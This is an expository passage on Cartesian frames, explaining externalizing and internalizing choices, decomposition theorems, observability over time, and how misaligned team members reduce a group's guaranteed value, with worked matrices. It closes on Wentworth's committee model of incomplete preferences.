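2. Split the agent's choice into two parts. One part picks a group. The other picks, for each group, the option to take if that group comes up. This second part is a function q that sends each group b to a member q(b), and A/B is the set of all such functions.
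3. Leave one part with the agent and move the other into the environment.

If the choice of group moves, the new frame is

(A/B, B × E, ⋆), where q ⋆ (b, e) = q(b) · e.

If the choice within the groups moves, it is

(B, A/B × E, ⋄), where b ⋄ (q, e) = q(b) · e.

Rohin Shah illustrates this with Alice, who decides whether to cook or eat out, and then which recipe to follow or which restaurant to visit. He gives no matrix, so the dishes here are invented: soup or curry if she cooks, and noodles or pizza if she goes out. Her frame has four rows and one column, because nothing else affects her dinner.

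The two groups are "cook", which contains soup and curry, and "eat out", which contains noodles and pizza. Moving the choice of group into the environment leaves the part of Alice that carries out the plan. This part must choose a dish for each group, so it has four options.

| **The part that carries out the plan** | cook | eat out |
|---|---|---|
| **soup or noodles** | soup | noodles |
| **soup or pizza** | soup | pizza |
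| **curry or noodles** | curry | noodles |
| **curry or pizza** | curry | pizza |

Moving the other choice leaves the part that sets the plan.

| **The part that sets the plan** | soup or noodles | soup or pizza | curry or noodles | curry or pizza |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **cook** | soup | soup | curry | curry |
| **eat out** | noodles | pizza | noodles | pizza |

Each matrix is the transpose of the other, because each part of Alice is the other part's whole environment. Shah compares this to hierarchical decision-making, in which a high-level planner chooses a subgoal and a low-level policy pursues it.

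Both parts are multiplicative subagents of Alice, and they are sisters, meaning that they can form a team equivalent to her. Alice controls 14 of the 16 properties of her dinner. The planning part controls only whether she cooks and its opposite, whether she eats out. The other part controls only four properties, such as "soup or noodles". It also observes whether she cooks, since its four rows cover every combination of a recipe and a restaurant. The planning part cannot observe "soup or noodles", because its own choice can affect whether that property holds. If the other part has settled on soup for cooking and pizza for eating out, cooking makes "soup or noodles" true and eating out makes it false.

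Commitments split Alice differently. If she commits to cooking, she has two options, soup and curry, and no possible world remains in which she eats pizza. If she commits to eating out, she has the other two options. We can see Alice as an agent who first picks one of these committed versions of herself and then lets it choose the dish. The part that carries out the plan is not a committed version of her, because it must be ready for both cases.

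In this example we sorted Alice's options by hand. We can also start from a question about the world, such as "does Alice cook?", and group two options together if the answer is the same for both in every environment. Externalizing the same question a second time has no effect, because the answer in each column is then the same for all the remaining options, so they form a single group.

### Internalizing: putting a choice back

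Internalizing is externalizing applied to the dual. It sorts the environment's options into a set of groups F, gives the agent the choice of group, and leaves the environment to pick a member of each group:

(F × A, E/F, ⋆), where (f, a) ⋆ q = a · q(f).

If we internalize "cook or eat out" in the frame of the part that carries out the plan, each column is a group of its own. The agent now picks one of two columns and one of four rows, for eight options in total, and the environment has only one option left. "Cook" gives soup when combined with either "soup or noodles" or "soup or pizza". Each dish appears twice, and merging the duplicates gives back Alice's original four options.

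Recombining the parts gives a frame biextensionally equivalent to the original, which is enough for Garrabrant and colleagues' proof. They claim in a footnote that the two frames are isomorphic, but eight rows cannot correspond one-to-one with four.

They also call internalizing "the inverse operation" of externalizing. That holds for Alice's dinner but not in general. Shah gives the example of externalizing something that the environment already determines. In each column of the original umbrella matrix, whether it rains is the same for "umbrella" and "no umbrella", so externalizing rain changes nothing. Internalizing it then gives the agent control over the rain, which produces the all-powerful agent, with four rows and one column. Externalizing rain again gives the matrix of the person who can see the weather. Garrabrant uses the difference between this matrix and the original as a test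 of what an agent can observe.

Internalizing also doesn't always undo externalizing, even when the choice belonged to the agent. If we externalize "is there an umbrella?" in the original matrix, each option is alone in its group, so the agent has only one row left. It becomes the powerless bystander, whose environment determines which of the four worlds occurs. Internalizing the same question restores the person's two rows, but the matrix now has four columns instead of two.

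| | always rain | always sun | rain only if there is an umbrella | rain only if there is no umbrella |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **umbrella** | ur | us | ur | us |
| **no umbrella** | nr | ns | ns | nr |

In the last two columns, the weather depends on the umbrella. These columns are spurious environments, like those in which Bob could respond to Alice's choice in the prisoner's dilemma. They appear because the bystander's four columns list every combination of umbrella and weather without showing whether one could depend on the other.

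A companion operation groups the columns by weather and lets the agent pick a member of each group. Applied to the bystander, it gives the four-row matrix in which the umbrella can depend on the weather. The other operation lets the weather depend on the person, so neither restores the original frame, in which the two are independent. The problem doesn't arise in Alice's dinner example because her environment had only one option.

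### Team members from both sides

Externalizing turns a team into one of its members. Seen from the other side, it also enlarges the environment, so a team member should be a sub-environment of the team as well as a subagent. This is true, and the converse holds too:

C ◃× D if and only if C ◃ D and C ◃* D.

Suppose first that C is a member of the team D. The member's options are X, her teammates' options are Y, and the options of the world outside the team are Z. The member's environment therefore has options Y × Z, while the team's environment has only Z. If we treat the environments as agents, the member's environment is a larger "team" made up of her teammates and the team's environment. In the football match, the team's environment is the opponents, and the player's environment is the opponents and the teammate. So D* ◃× C*, which implies D* ◃ C*, and this is the definition of C ◃* D.

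For the converse, suppose C = (A, E, ·) is both a subagent and a sub-environment of D = (B, F, ⋆). We must find suitable sets X, Y and Z.

1. Let X be A, let Z be F, and let Y be the set of all morphisms (g, h) from C to D. Assign to each a, (g, h) and z the world g(a) ⋆ z, which equals a · h(z) by the morphism equation.
2. If the agent chooses from X and the environment from Y × Z, every column is a copy of some column h(z) of C. Since C ◃ D, the covering definition guarantees that every column of C appears. The frame is therefore equivalent to C.
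3. If the agent chooses from X × Y and the environment from Z, every row is a copy of some row g(a) of D. Since D* ◃ C*, the covering definition applied to the duals guarantees that every row of D appears. The frame is therefore equivalent to D.

The sets meet the definition of a multiplicative subagent, so C ◃× D. The result also explains why a team member's matrix contains exactly the same worlds as the team's. One relation rules out extra worlds in the member's matrix, and the other rules out missing ones.

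Each driver satisfies only one of the conditions, so neither is a case of team membership. The driver who has given up the country road is a subagent of her earlier self but not a sub-environment, because her earlier matrix contains a 6 and her current one does not. The other driver's old frame, with rain, is a sub-environment of the new one without being a subagent.

### The second decomposition theorem

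The first decomposition theorem splits every subagent relation into a commitment and a team. The second splits morphisms, and it uses only the additive operations. There is a morphism from C to D if and only if there is a frame M with

C ◃+* M ◃+ D.

A morphism from C to D exists exactly when one can turn C into D by deleting environments and then adding options, up to duplicate rows and columns. Either step may leave the frame unchanged.

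Suppose the driver with two roads moves somewhere it never rains and discovers the country road there. A morphism leads from her old frame to her new one. The frame between them combines the old roads with the new weather.

| | cloudy | sunny |
|---|---|---|
| **seaside** | 5 | 7 |
| **highway** | 5 | 5 |

Deleting the rainy column from the old frame gives this matrix, and adding the row 6, 6 turns it into the new frame. The old driver is neither a subagent nor a sub-environment of the new one, because the old matrix has a 1 that the new one lacks and the new matrix has a 6 that the old one lacks. So the theorem also applies to changes that neither relation covers alone.

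The proof builds M in the same way. Let (g, h) be a morphism from C = (A, E, ·) to D = (B, F, ⋆).

1. Let M have C's options and D's environment, so M = (A, F, ⋄). Let a ⋄ f be the world g(a) ⋆ f, which equals a · h(f).
2. The column f of M is a copy of the column h(f) of C. M is therefore equivalent to C after one deletes every column that h does not reach, so C ◃+* M.
3. The row a of M is a copy of the row g(a) of D. M is therefore equivalent to D after one deletes every row that g does not reach, so M ◃+ D.

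Conversely, suppose that C ◃+* M ◃+ D. An additive subagent has a morphism to its superagent, so there is a morphism from M to D. There is also one from M* to C*, and swapping its two functions gives a morphism from C to M. Composing this with the morphism from M to D gives one from C to D.

M describes C's agent in D's environment. This makes precise the rough idea that a morphism from C to D leaves D's agent at least as well placed as C's. D's agent may have more options and may face fewer environments, and neither change can take away its control over any property. The theorem also explains the exception, which is the frame with one option and no environments. Every frame has a morphism to this frame, which results from deleting all the columns, but an agent with no possible environment is well placed only in a technical sense.

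The football player's frame has a morphism to the team's frame, so the theorem applies to her as well. Assuming that her teammate runs forward deletes the two columns in which he stays back. Her pass is then a through ball and her shot is a long shot. Adding the back pass gives the team's full matrix. This construction differs from adding the teammate to the agent because it holds his behaviour fixed and then adds the one thing the team could do only if he behaved otherwise.

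### Which line is the right one?

The bystander, the person with the umbrella and the all-powerful agent have frames over the same four worlds. Externalizing turns the person's frame into the bystander's, and internalizing turns it into the all-powerful agent's. All three frames can be accurate at once, as long as one keeps track of who the agent is. In the all-powerful frame, the agent is the person and the weather taken together, so internalizing the rain gives the person no power over it.

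Some differences between frames are matters of fact rather than choice, such as whether the person can see the weather before deciding about the umbrella. A matrix with the wrong number of rows misdescribes that fact. Internalizing rain and then externalizing it turns the frame for a person who cannot see the weather into the frame for a person who can. Applying the operations in sequence can therefore produce a false description from a true one. The operations guarantee relations between frames, such as C ◃× D, but each new frame still needs checking against the situation it describes.

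Shah thought this was a real advance. People working on AI safety had long discussed where to draw the line around an agent, and he knew of no earlier formalization as good. He particularly liked being able to compare different ways of drawing the line. Engineers already have to choose where to draw it. For example, *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes agents built on language models as a learned core joined to an engineered runtime, and either the core or the whole system could be the agent of a frame.

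We can compare different lines between agent and environment without knowing which is correct, and Garrabrant came to doubt that a correct one exists. In *Boundaries vs Frames* (2022), he writes that his later theory, finite factored sets, was largely an attempt to discover the one true way of splitting the world into independent parts, and that he no longer expects things to be so simple. For a physical organism, one can start from the atoms inside it, but there is no such obvious starting point for a gene, an algorithm, or an organism whose surroundings contain a prediction of it. In those cases, one may need several frames at once, with no finer division of the world from which all of them can be derived.

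## Learning and acting over time as a series of subagents

Learning something and then acting on it takes time, but a Cartesian frame doesn't represent time explicitly. Garrabrant handles this by treating whole policies as options and complete histories as worlds. *Time in Cartesian Frames*, the last post in his sequence, describes a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating means pushing a button every day for five years. A frame can represent all five years of pushing as a single row.

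To describe an agent that has already made some of its choices, Garrabrant externalizes those choices, which makes them part of the environment. The agent from that point on is a multiplicative subagent of the original agent, like a player on a team whose other member made the earlier choices.

### A two-step game

Garrabrant's example is a game in which Yosef picks the first digit of a three-digit binary number, Zoe picks the second, and Yosef picks the third. In a smaller version invented for illustration, the agent picks a bit x, sees a bit y that an opponent picked without knowing x, and then picks a bit z. A world is a string xyz, such as 011.

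The agent's policy consists of a value for x and a rule for choosing z after seeing y. There are two values and four rules, so the frame has eight rows. The opponent's choice gives two columns.

| | y = 0 | y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **x = 0, then z = 0** | 000 | 010 |
| **x = 0, then z = 1** | 001 | 011 |
| **x = 0, then z copies y** | 000 | 011 |
| **x = 0, then z is the opposite of y** | 001 | 010 |
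| **x = 1, then z = 0** | 100 | 110 |
| **x = 1, then z = 1** | 101 | 111 |
| **x = 1, then z copies y** | 100 | 111 |
| **x = 1, then z is the opposite of y** | 101 | 110 |

The agent sees y during the game, but y is not observable in this frame. If it were, the agent would have an option that follows the first row if y = 0 and the fifth row if y = 1. That option would give 000 and 110, but no row contains both, because the agent chooses x before seeing y and can use y only to choose z.

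Now externalize x. The eight options fall into two groups of four, one for each value of x. The remaining agent picks one option from each group, which it can do in 4 × 4 = 16 ways, and the environment picks both the group and y, which gives four columns. The 16 rows are all the ways of making z depend on x and y. Four of them are:

| | x = 0, y = 0 | x = 0, y = 1 | x = 1, y = 0 | x = 1, y = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
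| **z = 0** | 000 | 010 | 100 | 110 |
| **z copies y** | 000 | 011 | 100 | 111 |
| **z copies x** | 000 | 010 | 101 | 111 |
| **z = 1 only if x = y = 1** | 000 | 010 | 100 | 111 |

For any two rows, there is now a row that matches one of them when y = 0 and the other when y = 1, so y is observable. Each column fixes the value of x, so the agent can no longer control x, but it still controls z.

When the environment sets x instead of the agent, the agent has more options because it needs a plan for both values of x. In the first frame, an agent that picks x = 0 doesn't need a plan for x = 1, since that plan wouldn't affect the outcome.

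In Garrabrant's version, Zoe sees the first digit before she picks the second. She can also copy it or pick its opposite, so the full frame has four columns instead of two. Externalizing the first digit still gives the same 16-by-4 frame once duplicate columns are merged. The later frame is therefore the same whether or not the opponent could respond to the agent's first move.

### From two steps to a game of chess

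Rohin Shah explains the same idea with a game of chess in which Alice plays white and Bob plays black. Alice knows Bob's first move when she chooses her second. But in her frame for the whole game, she cannot observe Bob's first move, because her own first move comes before it. If we externalize her first move, Bob's first move becomes observable to the agent that makes her remaining moves. Externalizing her second move as well gives the frame for her third move onward, and so on through the game.

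Bob's first move has many possible values, so this example requires a definition of observation that covers more than yes-or-no properties. A partition V of W sorts the worlds into classes that do not overlap, such as one class for each move Bob might make. The agent observes V if, for every way of assigning one of its options to each class, it has a single option that acts like the assigned option in each class. For finite partitions, this is equivalent to being able to observe each class separately.

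Partitions also represent time. At a given moment, two histories belong to the same class if they agree on everything up to that moment. Later partitions are finer, because histories that agreed at first may differ afterwards. Garrabrant says that V is observable in C after time T if V is observable in External_T(C), the frame that results from externalizing T. For a series of ever finer partitions T₀, T₁, …, Tₙ, from a single class to one class per world, let Cᵢ be External_Tᵢ(C). Then

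Cₙ ◃× … ◃× C₁ ◃× C₀ ≃ C.

Each Cᵢ is the agent from time Tᵢ onward, which Garrabrant considers the most natural way to describe an agent that persists. The chain can also describe momentary agents. Each frame is a team member of the one before it, so it has a sister in that earlier frame, and one can treat these sisters as the agent's time slices.

As time passes in this sense, the agent never gains controllable properties and never loses observable ones. The two-step game has eight worlds and so 256 properties.

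| Moment | Rows × columns | Controllable | Observable |
|---|---|---|---|
| **before x** | 8 × 2 | 162 | 2 |
| **after x** | 16 × 4 | 16 | 16 |
| **after y** | 16 × 4 | 16 | 16 |
| **after z** | 1 × 8 | 0 | 256 |

The frame changes only when the agent makes one of its own choices, so it stays the same when the agent sees y. None of the agent's choices affect y, so externalizing "x and y" sorts the agent's options into the same two groups as externalizing x.

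The loss of control follows from team membership, since a member can't control anything that the team can't. The result about observation requires more than membership. Suppose one person decides whether to pack an umbrella without looking outside, and a companion who can see the weather may reverse her decision. Together they can observe rain, but the first person can't observe it alone.

The later agent can still observe whatever the earlier agent could, because after externalizing, each of its plans gives an option for every possible past. Suppose the earlier agent could observe S, and the later agent wants to follow plan q₀ if S holds and plan q₁ otherwise. For each possible past, q₀ and q₁ each give one of the earlier agent's options. The earlier agent already had an option equivalent to the first if S holds and to the second otherwise, so the later agent can use that option for that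 past. Doing this for every past gives it the plan it needs.

*Saving Time* (2021), a MIRI post in which Garrabrant leads up to his next theory, compares the passage of time to "a ritual in which opportunities are destroyed and knowledge is created". The description fits the move from 8 by 2 to 16 by 4, where the agent gives up x and can then act on y. The last line of the table is a less convincing example of gaining knowledge. After z, the agent observes all 256 properties because it is powerless, which makes every conditional policy trivial.

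### Taking an observer apart

An agent that observes whether it rains can combine any plan for rain with any plan for sun. We should therefore be able to split the agent into one part for rain and one for sun, then recombine them without losing or gaining anything. Garrabrant gives eight equivalent definitions of observability, several of which use this idea as a test. They all assume that W contains at least one world, and here we can also assume that the agent has at least one option.

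One of the tests uses assumptions and an operation called the product. For C = (A, E, ·) and D = (B, F, ⋆), the product is

C & D = (A × B, E ⊔ F, ⋄).

The agent chooses an option for each frame, and the environment then chooses which frame applies and a column in it. (In the sum, which joined committed agents, the agent chooses which frame applies.) The agent of C can observe S exactly when

C ≃ Assume_S(C) & Assume_{W∖S}(C),

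where W∖S contains the worlds outside S.

The person who can see the weather before deciding about the umbrella passes the test. Assuming rain gives a frame with one column, containing the worlds ur and nr, and assuming sun gives a frame with one column, containing us and ns. Each of these frames has two distinct rows, so their product has four rows and two columns, and it is the frame we started from. The person who cannot see the weather fails the test. The same two assumptions give the same two columns, so the product again has four rows, but this person's original frame has only two.

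A property that the agent can influence fails for a different reason. In both umbrella frames, assuming "there is an umbrella" deletes every column, and so does assuming the opposite. The product therefore has no columns from which to rebuild the original frame.

Another test for whether an agent can observe S treats the agent as a team of two. An agent is powerless outside S if, in every column where one of its options leads outside S, all its options lead to the same world. The agent of C can observe S exactly when C is equivalent to a tensor C₁ ⊗ C₂ in which C₁'s agent is powerless outside S and C₂'s agent is powerless inside it. For the person who can see the weather, one member of the team decides about the umbrella in case it rains, and the other decides in case it doesn't.

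| **The rain member** | rain | sun, umbrella | sun, no umbrella |
|---|---|---|---|
| **umbrella if it rains** | ur | us | ns |
| **no umbrella if it rains** | nr | us | ns |

The other member decides in case it is sunny.

| **The sun member** | sun | rain, umbrella | rain, no umbrella |
|---|---|---|---|
| **umbrella if it is sunny** | us | ur | nr |
| **no umbrella if it is sunny** | ns | ur | nr |

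Each member treats the other's decision as part of the environment. The tensor's rows are the four combinations of their choices, and its columns are the pairs of functions for which both frames give the same world. If the rain member is in the "rain" column, its choice settles whether the world is ur or nr, so the sun member must be in the matching column for rain. If it is sunny, the roles reverse. Only these two of the 81 possible pairs work, so the tensor is the 4-by-2 frame of the person who can see the weather.

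The last kind of test moves the property across the line between agent and environment and back. The agent of C can observe a partition V exactly when

C ≃ External_V(Internal_V(C)).

Let V be whether it rains. Internalizing V turns the original 2-by-2 umbrella frame into the all-powerful agent's frame, and externalizing V then gives the 4-by-2 frame. The result differs from the original frame, which shows that the person without a view of the weather cannot observe rain.

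Internalizing V in the 4-by-2 frame gives eight combinations of weather and policy. Half of them are duplicates, because when it rains, "umbrella only if it rains" has the same result as plain "umbrella". Merging the duplicates gives the same all-powerful agent, and externalizing V returns the 4-by-2 frame, so this person can observe rain.

Internalizing rain turns both frames into the same frame, so no operation could undo that step for both of them. Externalizing always gives the remaining agent a free choice for each value of the externalized choice, so it restores the frame of someone who could see the weather.

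Externalizing a property is not enough on its own to make it observable. A reader of Garrabrant's sequence conjectured that it was, and Garrabrant replied with the 2-by-2 frame, which externalizing rain leaves unchanged. In another reply, he suggested that "the agent can observe S once S is externalized" might be a weaker notion of observation that fits intuition better. Under the official definition, the person who can't see the weather doesn't observe whether they have an umbrella, because they control it. Under the weaker notion they would observe it, which fits intuition because most people would say that they know what they have just decided to carry.

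### Updateful and updateless observation

The product and the team agree on what an agent can observe, but Garrabrant interprets them as two views of observation. In the product, the part of the agent that handles rain is promised that it will rain. On this view, which Garrabrant calls updateful, an agent that observes something proceeds as if the worlds in which it does not observe it did not exist. In the team, the rain member is promised that its choices make no difference unless it rains. On this updateless view, the sunny worlds stay in the frame, and observing rain means becoming the part of oneself that affects only the rainy worlds.

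Only the updateless parts are subagents of the original agent. The part that chooses what to do in rain belongs to a team that makes up the whole person. The person under the assumption of rain is not a subagent of the person who can see the weather, because a morphism would have to match ur or nr with an entry in the sun column, and neither appears there.

A series over time can also be updateless or updateful. The series of partitions is updateless, because histories become distinct over time but none disappears. An updateful series would use ever smaller sets of worlds. In the two-step game, suppose the agent picks x = 0. Deleting the other rows leaves a 4-by-2 frame in which y is observable. If the agent then sees that y = 1, deleting the other column leaves a choice between 010 and 011. Picking z leaves a single world.

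Garrabrant and colleagues use the first of these updateful steps to model one agent before and after a commitment. The updateful approach matches the more familiar picture of a person who has made a choice and moved on. However, describing learning this way requires deleting columns, and the result is no longer a subagent of the earlier agent. The updateless series describes both commitment and learning with one relation.

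Garrabrant prefers the updateless view because it handles approximate observation better. For example, a person might be unable to see the weather but hear a forecast that is usually right. The part of them that acts on a forecast of rain can't be promised rain, because the forecast is occasionally wrong, but it can have only a small effect on sunny worlds. The updateless view can still treat this part as a subagent, with slightly more influence than it should have, whereas it is hard to make sense of a promise that is slightly false.

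This argument is plausible, but a frame cannot express how small the effect is. Without probabilities, one sunny day with a wrong forecast counts as much as a hundred. The person can observe the forecast if the worlds record it, but cannot observe rain at all.

### Gradual learning, order and logical time

The account covers learning in stages, as when Alice sees Bob's moves one after another. Each stage adds facts that she can use without restriction. The account does not cover an agent that gradually becomes more confident of a single fact, because a property is either observable or not at each moment.

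*Time in Cartesian Frames* suggests loosening the definition to require only some ways of responding to an observation, such as those that vary continuously with it. Two players could then each choose a probability while knowing the other's. If a player could respond in any way at all, they could always contradict what the other has observed, which leads to the kind of paradox that prevents an agent from observing what it controls. Continuous responses avoid this paradox. For instance, if one player matches the other's probability p and the other responds with 1 − p, both can settle on one half.

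Forgetting causes a related difficulty. Suppose that after picking z the agent forgets y and z, and then picks a fourth bit, u. It cannot make u depend on y, so y is not observable after x, even though the agent uses y to pick z. Since observables never decrease, a fact that the agent will later forget never counts as observed. If one treats the choice of u as a teammate's, one can still say that the part of the agent that picks z observes y.

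The modeler also has to supply the order of events. In the two-step game, the modeler could externalize z first, as if the agent had picked it before x. The remaining agent would choose a value of x for each of the four rules for z. It would lose control of z but couldn't observe anything new, because x still cannot depend on y. This backward series satisfies the theorem, which allows the observables to stay the same.

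Garrabrant sketches an alternative in which the order might emerge from the frame. One would list the pairs of partitions U and V for which some subagent of the agent can choose U while observing V. In the two-step game, one subagent can choose x while observing nothing, and another can choose z while observing x and y. The pairs in which the subagent can't choose more without observing less form a frontier that he thinks "looks a lot like time". When he wrote this, he preferred the account based on externalizing, but he wasn't certain of it.

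Garrabrant also noticed that agents gain observables when we describe the world in less detail, and wondered whether this and the passage of time might be the same phenomenon. For instance, the AI that checks whether a number is prime can observe the answer once the description leaves out whether the machine is hot. A comment on *Time in Cartesian Frames* gives evidence against a simple unification. If we replace every cool world with its hot counterpart, instead of deleting the temperature, the AI can observe primality, but the cool worlds no longer appear in the matrix. Externalizing never removes a world, so no choice of what to externalize could produce this frame.

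Thinking also takes time, which is hard to represent in a Cartesian frame. In the decision theory problem "agent simulates predictor", an agent receives a proof that it will take a certain action and then has to choose. If the agent could observe everything in the proof, it could adopt the policy of doing the opposite. Garrabrant would like to say that the agent's decision about how to respond to a proof comes before the proof in some "logical time", and that part of the proof is therefore not a true input. But a frame lists all the possible worlds from the start, which fits badly with an agent that hasn't yet worked out what follows from what it knows. He describes extending frames to handle this logical uncertainty as a major open problem.

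In his post for MIRI, he hopes to untangle such cases by placing an abstract version of an event at a different time from the event itself. In Newcomb's problem, an abstract model of the player's choice would come before the predictor fills the boxes, and the physical choice would come after. Cartesian frames can describe an event in more or less detail, but the partitions that represent time all come from one set of worlds at a single level of detail. *Finite Factored Sets*, which introduces his next theory, is about time itself.

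## The goals of the whole and the goals of its parts

A Cartesian frame describes what an agent can bring about, but not what it wants. Under Garrabrant's definition, a player can therefore be a subagent of a team whether or not she wants the team to win. In a comment on *Time in Cartesian Frames*, he calls the theory basically a calculus of what agents could do, and suggests adding an analysis of what they should do.

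### Adding utilities to a frame

The simplest addition is a utility function u, which assigns a number u(w) to each world w in W. Replacing every entry of the matrix with its utility is a coarsening, like the one in the snack example. A team and its members have frames over the same W, so we can use one function u to evaluate what each of them achieves. We can also give the team, Alice and Bob separate utility functions and ask how closely these agree.

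Expected utility also requires a probability p(e) for each column. The value of option a is then the sum over e of p(e) × u(a · e). These probabilities don't carry over from the team to a member. If we describe one football player instead of her team, her teammate becomes part of the environment, and we need probabilities for his behaviour that the team's frame didn't include.

A reader of Garrabrant's post hoped that frames could separate goals about the world from goals about an agent's own inputs. Someone who would refuse to be deceived into believing they had succeeded has a goal of the first kind, and someone who only wants to feel happy has a goal of the second. The technical meaning of "observable" makes this difficult, because the environment alone determines what an agent observes. If utility depends only on observables, all the options are equally good in any given column. But a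 person can influence what they will sense by tampering with their senses. A formal version of the distinction would need something like observability after a given time, with the tampering happening before then.

### When a teammate turns hostile

Garrabrant and colleagues pose three questions about a group and its members but do not answer them. Are the members' values aligned with the group's? How much do misaligned members affect the group's ability to act successfully? Which members are most important to keep aligned?

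An invented game partly answers the last two questions. Alice picks the row, Bob picks the column, and the entries are the team's utilities.

| | left | right |
|---|---|---|
| **top** | 6 | 5 |
| **bottom** | 10 | 0 |

Define the guaranteed value of a finite frame C as

v(C) = the maximum over a in A of the minimum over e in E of u(a · e).

The team has four options and one environment, so it can guarantee 10. In Alice's own frame, Bob is the environment, and she can guarantee 5 by choosing "top", while "bottom" guarantees 0. Bob can guarantee 6 by choosing "left". A hostile Bob therefore reduces the guaranteed value for the team's goals from 10 to 5, and a hostile Alice reduces it to 6. By this measure, keeping Bob aligned is more important than keeping Alice aligned.

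Alice gets 5 only if she knows to play safe. If she trusts Bob and picks "bottom", a hostile Bob can limit her to 0. Bob does not face this problem, because "left" is his best choice whether Alice is loyal or hostile. How much a misaligned member lowers the payoff therefore depends partly on whether the others know that member is misaligned.

Whether a team can guarantee an outcome also depends on how it combines its members' choices. In the button game, where either player can destroy the Earth, one hostile player removes the guarantee of safety. If Jack, Kate and Luke decide by majority whether to have a party, two who want it can ensure it even if the third is hostile. If two are hostile, the third can't ensure it.

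Externalizing a member, which moves that member's choice into the environment, never raises the guaranteed value. The guaranteed value v(C) is the largest t for which C's agent can ensure the property "utility is at least t". If C ◃ D and C's environment is nonempty, C's agent can ensure only what D's agent can, so v(C) ≤ v(D). In the game above, the team can match Alice's guarantee by combining her safest option with any choice of Bob's. Making a commitment also never raises an agent's guaranteed value.

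The guaranteed value has serious limits. It is calculated as if every misaligned member were an enemy, although many are only careless or want something unrelated. If Bob tosses a coin, Alice can expect 5.5 by choosing "top", and if Alice tosses a coin, Bob can expect 8. One bad column can also erase every difference between the members' guaranteed values. Suppose a meteor might strike and reduce the utility to 0 whatever anyone does. The team, Alice and Bob would then each have a guaranteed value of 0, so a hostile teammate would appear to do no harm. A measure that used probabilities would avoid this.

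### Rational members and irrational groups

Philosophers have debated the independence thesis, which says that rational individuals can form an irrational group, and irrational individuals a rational one. According to Garrabrant and colleagues, one way to test it has been to ask whether learning strategies that succeed in isolation also succeed in groups. That approach counts a group as rational if all its members succeed, and the group has no actions of its own. Frames give the group its own options, so one can apply the same standard, such as maximising expected utility, to the group and to each member.

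The game above supports the first half of the thesis, even if Alice and Bob both want what the team wants. "Left" is better for Bob whatever Alice does. "Bottom" is better for Alice only if she thinks the probability of "left" is above 5/9. If she thinks it is lower, she maximises expected utility by choosing "top", and the team gets 6. A single agent maximising expected utility for the team would have chosen the option worth 10. So aligned values are not enough for the group to act well, because its members also need to know what to expect of each other.

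When the members' goals differ, as in the prisoner's dilemma, members who each choose well can form a group that chooses badly, and members who each choose badly can form a group that chooses well. If Alice has the utilities in her matrix and Bob has the same ones for his side, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. But if both defect they get 1 each, and if both cooperate they get 2 each. Any utility function for the pair that increases when both members gain must therefore rank joint cooperation above joint defection. Two players who cooperate, though each is making a mistake by their own utilities, get the outcome that is better for the pair.

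One can resist this conclusion by denying that the pair is an agent. "Both cooperate" is an option for the pair, but neither player can choose it alone, and if they cannot communicate or make binding promises, nobody can choose it. We can still write down the pair's frame in the theory, but it is fair to call the pair irrational only if something in the world actually makes the pair's choices.

This differs from the problem in Arrow's theorem, a central result of social choice theory. Kenneth Arrow showed that when individuals each rank the same alternatives, one cannot always combine their rankings into a rational group ranking while meeting certain desirable conditions. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that frames concern actions rather than preferences, and that a group's options can differ from its members' options, whereas Arrow's individuals and group all rank the same set. But frames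 don't solve Arrow's problem, because the matrix doesn't provide a way to choose the team's utility function when Alice and Bob disagree about which worlds are better.

### Preferences as a committee

Another approach starts from the preferences of the whole and looks for parts that would explain them. Arguments known as coherence theorems are meant to show, roughly, that an agent either acts as if it maximises a utility function or wastes resources. For instance, an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay for each trade and end up with the option it started with. Wentworth (2019) argues in *Why Subagents?* that these theorems don't account for agents with incomplete preferences.

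His example is an agent that won't trade a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or the reverse, but would trade either for a pizza with both toppings. It is not indifferent between the two, because an indifferent agent would be willing to swap. No series of trades it accepts would bring it back to where it started, yet no ordinary utility function describes its preferences. They can be described as those of a committee of two, in which one member cares only about having pepperoni and the other only about having mushrooms. The committee accepts a trade only if it makes neither member worse off.

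Such a committee exists for any preferences over finitely many states, provided they contain no cycles. Each state gets a position in a space where each dimension is one member's utility, and the agent prefers B to A exactly when B is at least as high as A in every dimension and higher in at least one. The smallest number of dimensions that works is called the order dimension of the preferences, which is 2 for the pizzas.

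As a Cartesian frame, a vote with two vetoes has the same matrix as the button game, with "no change" in place of "destroyed". Wentworth adds a reason for each member to press or not, which the button game lacked.

Incomplete preferences matter most when an agent's history affects what it wants. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Wentworth says he had hoped to model an ideal financial market as a single maximiser of expected utility. He then came across a result in economics that such a market generally isn't one, even though nobody can extract free money from it. This is because the distribution of wealth among the traders depends on the market's history and affects what the market buys next. The traders will never vote to redistribute their own wealth, so the market has no preference between two distributions and stays with the one it has. Wentworth suspects that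 human behaviour, which also depends heavily on its history, resembles a committee more than a single maximiser. His argument does not cover uncertainty.

### Contracts between the members

Four years later, Wentworth withdrew part of this argument. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue that the members of such a committee can often do better by signing a contract, which makes the committee's preferences complete. In their example, David and John share a pizza, and either can veto a change of topping. The entries are their utilities.

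| | cheese | mushroom | pepperoni | anchovy | sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **David** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **John** | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

John vetoes a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a change from anchovy to pepperoni. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. They could agree in advance that each will sometimes give up his veto, with the probabilities set so that they have anchovy exactly as often as before. If this moves a tenth of the probability from mushroom to anchovy and another tenth from anchovy to pepperoni, David gains 0.2 in expected utility from the first shift and loses 0.1 from the second, while John loses 0.1 from the first and gains 0.2 from the second. Each gains 0.1 overall, because they have pepperoni more often and mushroom less often.

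The trick requires three states A, B and C, where the committee prefers B to A but has no preference between C and either A or B. Wentworth and Lorell show that without such a triple, every missing preference can be treated as a tie and a utility function can describe the committee. The pizzas in the 2019 post contain no such triple, since pepperoni and mushroom are the only pair without a preference. A utility of 0 for plain cheese, 1 for either topping and 2 for both describes that committee, provided it needs a small incentive to swap one topping for the other. The pizza example is therefore not a real exception, although markets may be.

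Wentworth and Lorell list several weaknesses in their argument. David and John think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. If they disagree about which trades will come up, there may be no pair of probabilities that suits them both, and bargaining over the terms can break down.

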